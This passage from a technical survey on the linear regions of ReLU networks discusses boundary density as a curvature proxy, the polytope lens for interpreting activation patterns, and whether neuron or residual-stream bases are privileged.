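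The density of boundaries also fell around the random points, so the boundaries must have moved elsewhere. A SplineCam plot of the exact regions on a plane through three training images showed that they had gathered near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The affine maps were also steepest there.

We would expect this if density follows curvature. A classifier that is confident about its training data can be almost flat around each image and change quickly between classes. Suppose its output rises from 0 to 1 over a ramp of width w. The slope is 1/w on the ramp and zero on either side, so it changes by 1/w at each end, for a total curvature of 2/w. The decision boundary is in the middle of the ramp, where the output is a straight line. As the ramp gets narrower, the curvature at its ends grows and moves closer to the boundary.

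Results with random labels support the same interpretation. When Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk trained on more randomly labelled digits, the second phase lasted longer and the final fall came later. A network that has to memorise individual images probably needs to bend near them, which would explain why the boundaries stay there.

The ramp example also shows that this evidence is indirect. Two boundaries are enough for a ramp of any steepness, so a network doesn't need to move thousands of boundaries towards it. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk mapped the size of the slopes on their slices, but did not measure the jumps between slopes. They argue that, according to approximation theory, pieces should concentrate where the function bends, much as in the spacing argument above. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the boundaries move long after the network has fitted its training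 data.

Batch normalisation is an exception. During training, it subtracts from each neuron's pre-activation the average over the current batch, so the neuron's boundary passes through the middle of the data unless the network then adds a large learned offset. In a convolutional network with batch normalisation, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk found higher densities near the data, a weaker final fall and no delayed robustness. In a ResNet18 trained on the full ImageNet data set, density rose throughout training. High density near the data in a network with batch normalisation may reflect the normalisation more than the function's curvature.

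These phases help reconcile some of the earlier results. Hanin and Rolnick's short runs seem to cover only the first two phases. They tentatively explained these phases by the network learning simple patterns before it memorises individual examples. Gamba and colleagues stopped many of their runs once the network fitted its labels, so those networks could still have had many boundaries near the training images that further training would have moved away. A count from a single moment in training is hard to interpret without knowing which phase the network is in.

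### A bound on slope

Patel and Montúfar, in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, tried to explain the link between density and robustness. Their local complexity, LC, is the density of boundaries near the data after adding random noise to the biases. They prove that

LC ≥ (Lc/C) · TV − corrections.

TV (total variation) is the mean slope over the data, L is the number of layers, and the constant c depends on the noise. For each layer, the part of the network above it has a Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which that part can increase the distance between two vectors. C is the largest of these constants.

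The proof compares both TV and LC with the sum of the neurons' gradient norms. By the chain rule, the slope of the output is at most C times the sum of the gradient norms in any one layer. Summing this bound over all L layers gives L · TV ≤ C times the sum of the gradient norms over all neurons. The formula for LC contains the same gradient norms, each multiplied by the probability density of that neuron switching at the input. LC is therefore at least c times the sum over all neurons, minus corrections for neurons that are far from switching or cannot affect the output.

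If C and the corrections stay fixed, a low density forces the mean slope to be low. This matters for robustness because common attacks follow the gradient and become less effective when it is small. But the bound doesn't involve changes in slope, so it doesn't measure curvature. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes the straight line f(x) = x. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, its two neurons give a density of about 8 boundaries per unit length at x = 0, although the original function has no curvature. Conversely, multiplying the tent's output weights by 10 multiplies its curvature, mean slope and C by 10, but leaves the density and the ratio TV/C the same, so the bound can't be used to detect the change.

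Patel and Montúfar tested the relationship on a network with four layers of 200 neurons and 1,000 digit images. When the initial weights were twice as large as in the usual He initialisation, density and mean slope fell together late in training while accuracy on adversarial examples rose. With the usual initial weights, density still fell and robustness still improved, but the mean slope sometimes went up. Repeating the experiment eight times gave similar results.

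Patel and Montúfar attribute the rise in slope to growth in C, which would allow TV to increase without violating the bound. To check this, they estimated C from the product of the weight matrices in the later layers. They call the estimate crude but treat it as an upper limit, which it isn't in general. The product gives the slope when every neuron is on, and other activation patterns can give steeper slopes. For the whole tent, the product is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, although the slope reaches 1 in places. Their explanation may well be right, but this estimate can't confirm it. They also say that the relationship between density and slope seems richer than the theorem describes, which makes density an uncertain guide even to slope.

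### Single regions and averages

Part of the disagreement about regions is over how much their details matter. A network retrained from different random weights may learn nearly the same function with the region boundaries in quite different places. In that case, the exact size and shape of one region tell us little about the function. An average over many regions may still be informative, because the differences between runs cancel while any real concentration of boundaries remains.

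If boundaries fall on a line independently and at random, with a fixed average density, the standard deviation of the gap between neighbours equals its mean. A single gap is therefore almost useless for estimating the density. A count with an expected value of n has a standard deviation of √n. In an efficient fit, doubling the curvature multiplies the density by 1.41. To detect this difference at two standard deviations, we need to expect about 56 boundaries in the less curved place and 79 in the more curved one.

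However, averaging reduces the noise in density without making it a measure of curvature. With 78,000 crossings on a loop, the random error would be only about 0.4%, yet the rank correlations for VGG8 were close to zero. Most of the remaining variation in density must therefore come from something other than departure from a straight line.

A related dispute is about tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics that replaces addition with the maximum and multiplication with addition. A polynomial then becomes the maximum of several affine functions, which is convex and piecewise linear. Any ReLU network can be written as a difference g − h of two such functions. For the tent, we can use g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2) and h(x) = 2 ReLU(x − 1).

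Critics consider these tools a poor match for neural networks. ReLU is one of several activation functions that work well, so the exact linear pieces may just result from that choice. They think the network is approximating something closer to a smooth function, and that we usually want only approximate answers about it. Algebraic geometry is better suited to exact quantities, such as the degree of a polynomial, and doesn't easily handle many functions applied one after another.

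Defenders reply that a theory of piecewise linear functions could plausibly help with networks that compute such functions. Convex functions are easier to analyse than general ones, so splitting f into g and h may simplify some problems. They also point out that algebraic geometry has been useful for approximate and statistical questions, and that tropical methods have contributed to the theory of linear programming. However, the split isn't unique. Adding ReLU(x − 0.5) to both g and h leaves the tent unchanged, just as adding the cancelling pair of neurons did. The number of pieces in g and h, like the number of activation regions, can therefore change when the function doesn't.

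Some defenders suggest recording how much the derivative changes across each boundary as well as where the boundary is. The theory of polyhedral currents does this in a general setting. For a ReLU network, the result is much the same as the Hessian made of slope jumps described earlier, and critics note that the ordinary theory of distributions, which includes the Dirac delta, already covers it. Both sides would weight a boundary by its jump, but it is still unclear whether the exact arrangement of the regions predicts anything that the weighted average misses. So far, the case that it does seems to rest more on plausibility than on a successful prediction.

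### When a count can stand in for curvature

We rarely need a proxy for curvature along a line. If we extend the line search used by Gamba and colleagues through the output layer, we also get the slope along the line in each region, and subtracting neighbouring slopes gives the jump in slope at each boundary. This avoids most of the computation that led Novak and colleagues to count switches instead. Like the count, the sum of the jumps reflects curvature only along that line.

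Away from lines, measuring every jump may be too expensive. A count is then a reasonable substitute for curvature if it passes the following checks:

1. **Compare like with like.** Compare places within one network, or networks with the same architecture, normalisation and training procedure. Dividing by the number of neurons helps when sizes differ, but does not make different architectures comparable.
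2. **Check the phase of training.** Repeat the count at several points in training, since boundaries can gather near the data and leave again without much change in ordinary accuracy.
3. **Measure some jumps.** Compute the slope on both sides of a random sample of boundaries in each place. If the average jump differs, multiply the count by it. Use a large sample, because a few boundaries may carry most of the curvature. In the tent with 100 tiny neurons, a sample of 20 of the 103 boundaries misses all three large jumps about half the time.
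4. **Count enough boundaries.** Expect at least 50 or 60 in each place to detect a doubling of curvature, and more if the boundaries are clustered.
5. **Change the scale.** Repeat the estimate with a different radius or noise level. If the ranking of the places changes, it applies only at one scale.
6. **Test the proxy on lines.** Choose a few dozen lines through the places of interest and compute both the count and the sum of the jumps. If the two rank the lines differently, use the jumps.

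## Grouping inputs by activation pattern

Regions might still be useful as units of meaning, even if counting them is a poor way to measure curvature. Black and colleagues call this idea the "polytope lens", where "polytope" is another word for region.

### The case against neurons and directions

The simplest way to interpret a network is to look for the meaning of each neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Black and colleagues show one neuron that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and another, in the language model GPT2-Medium, that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. The usual alternative is to look for meaningful directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. On this view, the direction of an activation vector determines what it represents, and its length determines how strongly.

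Directions can also have several meanings. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the features can't all have perpendicular directions, so activating one partly activates others. A ReLU can remove this interference. Suppose neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron that computes ReLU(A + B − 1.5) outputs 0.5 when a car wheel sets both A and B to 1, and zero when a cat ear activates only A. This computation depends on the threshold, which a list of directions leaves out.

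A direction also leaves out the length of an activation vector. In a linear network without biases, doubling the vector doubles every class score and leaves their order unchanged. In a ReLU network, doubling it can switch later neurons on or off. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar in the image classifier InceptionV1, the prediction changed to cheetah. A direction therefore seems to keep its meaning only within some range of lengths, and they hoped that region boundaries would show where this range ends. They still wanted to use directions within a region, where the network is affine and directions work as usual.

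### Distances between patterns

Each input produces an activation pattern over a chosen range of layers, which Black and colleagues call a spline code. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of neurons whose states differ. A clustering algorithm uses this distance to group inputs with similar codes, and a person then looks for what the inputs in each cluster have in common.

The argument for using Hamming distance is that two regions that share a face usually differ in only one neuron, so their affine maps differ only by that neuron's contribution. If no neuron has unusually large weights, the maps should on average differ more as this distance grows. Black and colleagues suggest that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar maps.

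The tent function from earlier sections shows what the distance can miss:

| Inputs | Neurons that differ | Outputs | Slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0 of 3 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 1 and 1 |
| 0.95 and 1.05 | 1 of 3 | 0.95 and 0.95 | 1 and −1 |
| −1 and 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The inputs 0.05 and 0.95 have the same activation pattern but very different outputs. The patterns of −1 and 3 differ at every neuron, yet the network applies the same affine map to both inputs. Hamming distance, like a region count, weights every switch equally, so each of the 100 tiny neurons added to the tent earlier would count as much as the neuron that switches at the tent's peak.

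A more direct comparison would use the size of the difference between the two matrices, ‖W₁ − W₂‖_F. Black and colleagues mention this measure in a footnote but do not report whether Hamming distance tracks it in their networks.

As the earlier comparison with counting crossings showed, Hamming distance can also miss boundaries between two inputs. *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) describes it as the minimum number of regions on a path between them, but it is really only a lower bound on the number of switches. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, measure this effect. If a straight line passes through the patterns π₁, π₂, …, πₙ, and d is the Hamming distance, their folding measure is

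χ = 1 − maxᵢ d(πᵢ, π₁) / Σᵢ d(πᵢ, πᵢ₊₁).

For the function g(x) = ReLU(t(x) − 0.5), where t is the tent function, the distance from the starting activation pattern goes 0, 1, 2, 1 as x moves from 0.2 to 1.7. There are three switches along this line, but the distance never exceeds 2, so χ = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. With a single hidden layer, χ is always zero because a line crosses each hyperplane at most once.

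Lewandowski and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and found folding on about 35% of paths between digits when the network had two layers of 30 neurons, and on 97% when it had two layers of 300. The amount of folding did not change much, so the distance between the activation patterns at the two ends of a path may undercount switches on most paths, but not by much on each.

*The Space Between* (2025) points out that folding can even make a region's activation pattern closer to that of a distant region than to that of a region in between. If we give g three copies of its last neuron, the patterns at 0.2 and 1.7 differ in one neuron. The pattern at 0.7 differs from the one at 0.2 in three neurons and from the one at 1.7 in four.

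### What the clusters contained

In very small networks, many inputs have exactly the same activation pattern, so grouping them doesn't require a clustering algorithm. In *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, Picchiotti and Gori (2021) trained a network with hidden layers of four and two neurons on ten true-or-false variables. The correct answer was yes if v₁ and v₃ were both true, or if v₂ was true and v₃ was false. The other seven variables were noise.

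The trained network used three patterns: one for all inputs whose answer was no, and one for each of the two ways to get a yes. The affine map for the pattern "v₁ and v₃" gave v₂ a weight of zero, as expected. But when Picchiotti and Gori removed a penalty on neuron activity from training, the network solved the same task with eight patterns, one for each combination of the three relevant variables. The groups therefore depend on how the network was trained as well as on the task.

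Large networks have so many regions that two inputs rarely fall in the same one. Black and colleagues therefore grouped inputs with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points in dense areas and leaves isolated points unassigned. They clustered the raw activations of one branch of layer 4c in InceptionV1, taken at a fixed position in the image, and found groups for particular kinds of animals.

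They ran tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a large text collection, through the language model GPT2-small. They then clustered the pre-activations in its MLP layers, which process each token separately, both directly and after reducing them to on-off codes. GPT2-small has no exact linear regions because it uses GELU, but the codes can still record whether each pre-activation is above zero.

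Most of the clusters of raw activations seemed to have a single meaning, such as DNA strings or a particular emotional state. The codes gave similar results. A cluster from an early layer grouped "http" with "https", while clusters from later layers contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials, spans of time, decimal points, and references to figures and tables. Some clusters were harder to name. Black and colleagues label one as words followed by commas, but add a question mark to the label.

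They also looked for directions using non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a set of vectors as sums of a few non-negative components. In layer 4 of GPT2-small, they computed 64 components and compared each with the clusters of codes. The inputs closest to each component mostly shared one meaning. They found similar directions in InceptionV1, and concluded that some directions keep their meaning across many regions.

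This conclusion is only partly justified. Under a strong version of the polytope lens, the meaning of a direction changes with the vector's magnitude, but Black and colleagues compared activations with components by cosine similarity, which ignores magnitude. Their plots therefore can't show whether short and long vectors in the same direction have different meanings.

### Whether the regions explain the clusters

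Clustering the raw activations also works, which weakens the case for regions. Black and colleagues point out that networks compute approximately smooth functions, so small enough neighbourhoods should have consistent meanings, and they expect any algorithm that groups nearby activations or codes to find such clusters. The clusters therefore show that similar activations tend to have similar meanings, but not that meanings change at the points where neurons switch. Evidence for that would be codes giving better clusters than raw activations, preferably as judged by people who don't know which method produced which cluster. The paper doesn't make this comparison.

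The paper also doesn't show clusters for an untrained network, although it includes untrained networks in other experiments. This comparison matters because even random ReLU layers give similar inputs similar activation patterns. If two vectors are at an angle θ and the layer has random weights and no biases, the expected share of neurons that are active for one vector but not the other is θ/π. On average, that is a sixth of the neurons for vectors 30° apart and half for perpendicular vectors.

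An untrained language model would therefore probably produce some sensible clusters. For example, all commas start from the same token vector, so many of them should end up together. Nothing would lead it to group different terms for patients, so a cluster of these terms is better evidence that the network has learned something. But the raw activations may already contain the learned similarity, in which case the codes would merely preserve it. Separating these explanations would require clustering both raw activations and codes, in both a trained and an untrained model.

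A reader of the original post raised a related problem. If a single direction has several meanings, the polytope lens implies that it passes through several regions, each with one meaning. It would be surprising if each input's position along that direction were enough to separate these meanings. But Black and colleagues clustered whole vectors, which have 3,072 entries in GPT2-small. It is much less surprising that similar inputs are close together when one compares that many numbers.

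### Boundaries between classes

Black and colleagues also predicted that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. A two-dimensional slice through the input space of a late layer of InceptionV1 contained too many boundaries for them to see a clear difference. So, for pairs of images, they divided the Hamming distance between the codes by the Euclidean distance between the activation vectors.

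In the trained network, the density was lower for pairs from the same class, and the difference was larger in later layers. The difference was small but highly statistically significant (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). In an untrained network, same-class pairs did not have a lower density.

Geometry could explain part of the difference. Suppose all the boundaries are hyperplanes through the origin with random orientations, and all activation vectors have the same length R. The number of boundaries between two vectors is proportional to the angle θ between them, but the distance between them is 2R sin(θ/2). The number of boundaries per unit distance therefore grows with the angle, because the line between two widely separated vectors passes closer to the origin, where the boundaries are more crowded. If same-class pairs are 60° apart and different-class pairs are 90° apart, this density is about 6% higher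 for different-class pairs, even though the boundaries don't depend on class.

The untrained network doesn't rule this out, because its activations probably don't separate the classes by angle. Black and colleagues note that their untrained network gave almost the same output for different images, possibly because of batch normalisation. Comparing pairs with equal angles and lengths in the trained network would be a better control.

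They also followed curved paths that rotate gradually from one activation vector to another, which avoids most of this problem because the paths don't cut towards the origin. They describe the results as similar, but call the increase in density between classes "relatively weak" in their example.

### Scaling an activation vector

The last prediction was that a direction changes its meaning when scaling carries it through a dense set of boundaries. Black and colleagues tested this by scaling activation vectors in inception3a, an early layer of InceptionV1, and recording the boundary density and class scores.

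The density of boundaries peaked about halfway between the original vector and the origin. It fell as they scaled the vector up, but the predicted class still changed at large scales, where there were few boundaries. They concluded that the evidence only partly supports the prediction, and that boundaries seem to mark the lower end of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. The peak was absent in the untrained network, but it also appeared along random directions, so it may have little to do with the meaning of any particular direction.

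The predicted class can change inside a region, where there is no boundary. If one score is s and another is 2s − 3, where s is the scale, the second overtakes the first at s = 3 even though no neuron switches there. In a single layer, each neuron switches at most once as s increases from zero, so past some scale there are no more boundaries, but the scores keep changing at different rates.

### Objections and replies

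Readers of the post objected that every ReLU network, even one with random weights, divides its space into regions. The existence of regions is therefore not evidence that they help explain what a trained network has learned. A defender of the directions view also replied that it doesn't require the network to be linear. Its proponents look for meaningful directions after each nonlinear step and treat the nonlinearity as part of the computation that turns one set of directions into another.

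The objector's example was a small transformer that does modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The network represents the two numbers by sines and cosines, and its nonlinear layers combine these into directions that represent the sum. We can understand this circuit without listing any linear regions.

Another objection was based on layer normalisation. Transformers apply it before each layer reads the residual stream, the vector that carries information from layer to layer, and it rescales every vector to roughly the same length. If a vector's meaning depended on which region it was in, this rescaling could change the meaning, so training should favour meanings that depend only on the vector's direction.

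The reply was that this seemed reasonable, but that directions and regions can both be meaningful. If all boundaries pass through the origin, every region contains all positive multiples of its vectors. The affine map then has no offset, so f(sv) = sf(v) for any positive s, and regions behave much like directions. A further point in the reply was that each layer is still nonlinear, so an explanation would probably have to account for this somewhere.

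*Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, a later post, makes the objection more precise. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, v and 10v therefore become the same vector, and a single MLP layer gives the same output for both.

"Monosemantic" in the title means only that one affine map applies, which is weaker than having one meaning for a human reader. A commenter pointed out that adding other directions to v can still move it into a different region. The scale of v can also matter over several layers. If the MLP adds the same output m to v and to 10v, the next layer receives v + m or 10v + m, which generally point in different directions.

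Perhaps the hardest objection to the polytope lens is that clusters do not split into parts. If "sunny day" is a direction, we can add it to the representation of a duck to get a duck on a sunny day, but there is no obvious way to do this with clusters. "Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" acknowledges this, and also that a cluster with one meaning may stand for a combination of simpler features. Ten directions are enough to represent ten independent yes-or-no features, but covering every combination takes 1,024 clusters. The paper suggests looking for directions among the codes instead, but expects these directions to interact in ways that would prevent simply adding them.

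### What became of the idea

Comparing activation patterns is also useful for purposes other than finding units of meaning. *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks* (2020) used pattern distance in training to encourage a network to process nearby inputs in the same way. Hamming distance gives no useful gradient because it changes only in jumps, so the method replaces it with a smooth approximation. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) clusters inputs by Hamming distance to help recognise inputs unlike the training data. Other researchers have used region statistics to detect toxic text, as a later section describes.

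Some recent interpretability work keeps the idea of local regions but drops the on-off patterns. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe the residual stream as a collection of overlapping Gaussian clouds. Each cloud has a centre μ and its own matrix W, whose ten columns give the main directions in which activations vary around the centre:

x = μ + Wz + noise.

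Up to 32,000 clouds were fitted to each of two layers in the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some clouds covered a single word in varying contexts, and others covered a broad topic such as films. A concept such as emotions was usually spread across several neighbouring clouds.

This model partly answers the objection about decomposition, because it gives each activation both a region and a position along several directions within that region. Shafran and colleagues compared it with sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Moving an activation towards the centre of a cloud usually steered the language model's text towards a concept more effectively than moving it along a sparse autoencoder's direction. This is better evidence for regions as units of meaning than the earlier clusters, because it tests whether changing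 an activation's region changes the language model's behaviour. But these regions are defined by where activations concentrate rather than where neurons switch on or off, so the result doesn't support using activation patterns to find meaningful regions.

Lee Sharkey, joint lead author of the polytope paper, later co-founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and became best known for early work on sparse autoencoders. By the time of his podcast interview with Filan (2025), *41 - Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, he had moved to the interpretability company Goodfire and was dissatisfied with sparse autoencoders too. He, Dan Braun (who also co-wrote the polytope paper) and others had developed a method that divides a network's weights instead of its activations.

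The method looks for components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, meaning its matrices have low rank, and as few components as possible should be necessary for any one input. During training, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input, runs the network again with only the most important ones, and adjusts them so that the network reproduces its original output.

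Like this approach, the polytope lens identifies the part of the weights that a network uses for a given input, but its activation patterns keep or remove whole neurons. Sharkey told Filan that he did not want to assume that neurons are the right axes.

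## Checking whether a description depends on the neuron basis

Sharkey's doubt about neurons as axes raises two questions. The first is whether a description changes when we write a layer's activations in other coordinates. The second is whether the network's neuron axes behave differently from random directions. If they do, researchers call the neuron basis privileged. The answers can differ, since rotating a layer's coordinates never changes the distance between two activation vectors, even if the neuron basis is privileged.

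### Changing the weights without changing the function

In a hidden ReLU layer, two kinds of weight change always leave the network's function the same. We can permute the neurons if we reorder the columns of the next weight matrix to match. We can also rescale a neuron by multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α.

If a layer's inputs to the ReLU are rotated, the next layer's weights generally can't be changed to compensate. Suppose that ReLU(Az) = B ReLU(z) for some invertible matrices A and B and every vector z. The right-hand side has kinks only where a coordinate of z is zero, so each row of A must have a single nonzero entry. This entry must be positive, because ReLU(−z₁) is nonzero only where ReLU(z₁) is zero. A can therefore only permute and rescale the neurons. Some networks allow other changes, such as giving any value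 to the outgoing weights of a neuron that is never on.

The residual stream of a transformer allows more changes of basis, because no activation function acts on its coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out that every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix. We can therefore replace the stream vector x by Rx if we also multiply every writing matrix by R on the left and every reading matrix by R⁻¹ on the right.

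Without normalisation, R can be any invertible matrix. But most transformers normalise the vector before a layer reads it. RMSNorm divides x by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the length of x, so R must preserve lengths, which leaves only rotations and reflections. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Both methods usually multiply each coordinate by a learned scale. If we move the scales into the reading matrices and the subtraction into the writing matrices, LayerNorm becomes plain RMSNorm, and any rotation leaves the function unchanged.

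The next table shows which descriptions survive each change.

| Description | Permuting neurons | Rescaling neurons | Rotating the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian, linear regions, total curvature and absolute deviation, all measured from the input | Same | Same | Same |
| Activation regions, and Hamming distance between patterns | Same | Same | Same |
| Distances between vectors of neuron outputs | Same | Changes | Same |
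| Sum of squared weights | Same | Changes | Same |
| Density of boundaries with noisy biases | Same | Changes | Same |
| Value or sign of one residual-stream coordinate | Same | Same | Changes |

The first row holds because its quantities depend only on the function from input to output. The Jacobian from a hidden layer to the output, however, depends on that layer's coordinates. Multiplying a neuron's output by α divides the matching column of the Jacobian by α, so even the mean slope changes.

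The table also supports clustering on-off codes, as Black and colleagues did, rather than raw activations. In a ReLU network, we can rescale the neurons without changing the network's output until one neuron dominates the distances between raw activations. This could completely change the clusters of raw activations, but the codes and their clusters would stay the same. The argument doesn't apply to their language model, because it uses GELU, which doesn't allow this rescaling.

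### Noise of a fixed width

Patel and Montúfar's density, which adds noise of standard deviation σ to every bias, depends on the scale of each neuron. For a first-layer neuron with weight vector w and pre-activation z, the contribution at an input is

(‖w‖/σ) · φ(z/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density. Rescaling the neuron by α turns this into

(α‖w‖/σ) · φ(αz/σ),

which is what we would get by dividing σ by α for this neuron alone. With σ = 0.1, the tenfold rescaling that lowered the tent's density at x = 0.9 raises it from about 4 to about 40 at the boundary itself, x = 1. Rescaling can therefore reverse the ranking of two inputs without changing the function.

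We can fix this by setting each neuron's σ to a fixed multiple of the average size of its gradient over the data. Rescaling the neuron then also rescales its noise, so the density stays the same. The multiple is roughly a distance in input space, which makes it easier to interpret than a noise level for biases, but we still have to choose it.

### Counting boundaries in different directions

Linear regions survive every change in the table, but counting them can still give a result that depends on the directions of the neurons. Take a network with two inputs and 800 hidden neurons:

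f(x, y) = 0.01 Σₖ [ReLU(x − 0.01k) + ReLU(y − 0.01k)],

where k runs from −200 to 199. Half of the neurons respond only to x and the other half only to y, and their boundaries are 0.01 apart.

As x increases, the slope of f in the x direction rises by 0.01 at each boundary, or 1 per unit of distance. The same holds for y. Where x and y are both between −2 and 2, f therefore equals (x² + y²)/2 plus an affine function, with an error of at most 0.000025. This approximation is a round bowl, with a second derivative of 1 along every unit vector.

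The boundaries form a square grid. A step of length 1 along the x-axis crosses about 100 vertical lines and no horizontal ones. A step of length 1 along the diagonal moves 1/√2, or 0.71, in each coordinate, so it crosses about 71 lines of each kind, or 141 in total. The count is √2 times as large, although the curvature is the same.

With d inputs and the same construction, a diagonal step moves 1/√d along each axis and crosses d · 100/√d = 100√d boundaries. For a digit image with 784 pixels, that is 28 times as many as a step of the same length along one axis crosses.

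Adding up the jumps in slope along the path correctly gives the same total in both directions. On the axis, 100 jumps of 0.01 add up to 1. On the diagonal, each boundary meets the path at 45°, so the slope along the path jumps by only 0.0071, but there are 141 jumps, which also add up to 1.

The same reasoning applies to boundaries in any arrangement. Suppose that family i consists of parallel boundaries with unit normal nᵢ, that a unit step along nᵢ crosses ρᵢ of them, and that the gradient jumps by cᵢ at each. A unit step in direction v then gives

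crossings = Σᵢ ρᵢ |v·nᵢ| and curvature = Σᵢ ρᵢ cᵢ (v·nᵢ)².

Even if all the jumps cᵢ are equal, the count weights each boundary by |v·nᵢ|, while the curvature uses (v·nᵢ)². The count therefore gives too much weight to boundaries that the path crosses at a shallow angle.

We can also build the bowl from neurons that respond to (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. The new network computes almost the same function, up to an affine term, but now the diagonal crosses 100 boundaries and the axis crosses 141. Choosing different neurons has reversed which direction crosses more boundaries. This is consistent with the table, which covers only changes that leave the function exactly the same. Here the function changes by a few hundred-thousandths, and its regions change completely.

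The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob, a critic of methods based on exact regions, guessed that region statistics depend on neuron directions, and in this example they do. The effect is smaller when the neurons point in many directions. With four equally spaced directions instead of two, the largest count is about 8% above the smallest. In a trained network, we can avoid most of the problem by comparing paths with the same direction in different places or by averaging over many random directions, and we can avoid it entirely by measuring the jumps.

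### Activation functions and the neuron axes

A ReLU layer is not symmetric under rotation, so its neuron axes are privileged by design. It is less obvious whether the trained network's activations align with those axes at all. Early tests on image classifiers gave conflicting results. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) found that the images that most strongly activated random combinations of neurons were as easy to interpret as those that most strongly activated single neurons. Network Dissection, a 2017 method, compared each neuron's response with labelled parts of images and found fewer matches after the layer was rotated.

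The rotation test in Network Dissection seems to me stronger evidence about the neuron axes than looking at the top few images. A rotation keeps all the information in the layer and changes only how it is divided among the coordinates. The top few images are weak evidence because the images furthest along almost any direction are similar to each other.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) measures how activations align with a suspected basis without interpreting any neuron. For each pair of axes in that basis, the method rotates a direction through the plane containing them. At each angle, it records the fraction of activation vectors within a cone around that direction, for example those within about 26° (cosine at least 0.9). If activations cluster around the axes, this fraction peaks whenever the direction passes an axis.

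Bird built activation functions that act along axes other than the standard coordinates, to separate the effect of the activation function from that of the coordinates. One small network had a 24-neuron layer in which tanh acted along 48 directions. The networks were autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, in this case small images. Bird avoided normalisation and used gradient descent with momentum, so that nothing else in the training would favour particular axes. The networks also had no activation function just before the measured layer, where one could have pushed the vectors towards certain directions.

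After training, the activations gathered around the directions that the activation function used rather than the standard axes. Untrained networks showed no such pattern. This is good evidence that the activation function can determine which axes the activations follow, at least in small autoencoders. The alignment was uneven. In some planes the share of vectors in the cone varied by around 90% of the data set, while in many others it hardly changed. A peak shows only that many activations point the same way, so a further test on labelled groups of inputs is needed to decide whether an axis has one meaning. Bird reports that some neurons passed this test.

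### The residual stream and Adam

Tim Dettmers, who studies large language models at low numerical precision, found that a few residual-stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. This conflicts with the symmetry argument, which implies that residual-stream coordinates should behave like random directions. Elhage and colleagues investigated why these outliers line up with coordinates. If feature directions were random, a feature of size 1 would contribute only about 1/√d to each of d coordinates, which is 0.03 for a stream with 1,280 coordinates.

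They trained a language model of that width with 200 million parameters and counted the coordinates that ever exceeded 6 in absolute value on a test batch. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of them. The threshold is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. They calculated it across the coordinates of each token's vector, then averaged over many tokens.

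A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like independent Gaussian samples, and sums of Gaussians are Gaussian. A stream whose features point in random directions should therefore also have a kurtosis of 3. Outliers raise the kurtosis sharply. If 1,279 coordinates are standard Gaussian samples and one equals 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

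The kurtosis of the trained model's activations was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to them, it fell to almost exactly 3, as the argument predicts. A high value shows that the basis is privileged, but a value of 3 doesn't rule this out, because Gaussian features would also produce 3.

They then tested three possible causes:

- **LayerNorm.** They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single learned scale, which treats all rotated coordinate systems alike. The model performed just as well, and the outliers remained.
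- **Rounding in the trained model.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model might do better if it kept large and small values in separate coordinates. Rotating all the weights of the trained model barely changed its loss.
- **Rounding during training.** They trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. Both learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis in their residual streams was about 3.

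In the last test, one of the two models used the same rotation in every layer, and its outliers reappeared in the rotated coordinates in which the layers do their computation. The other model used a different rotation in each layer, and its outliers nearly vanished. The layers therefore seem to produce outliers together, which requires them to share coordinates.

After ruling out these causes, Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Adam divides the recent average gradient of each weight by the root of its recent average squared gradient. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each entry. For example, if two weights have the gradient (3, 4), stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a step proportional to (3, 4), and Adam takes one proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that this gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam's step is proportional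 to (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. The rotation therefore changes the direction of Adam's step but not of SGD's.

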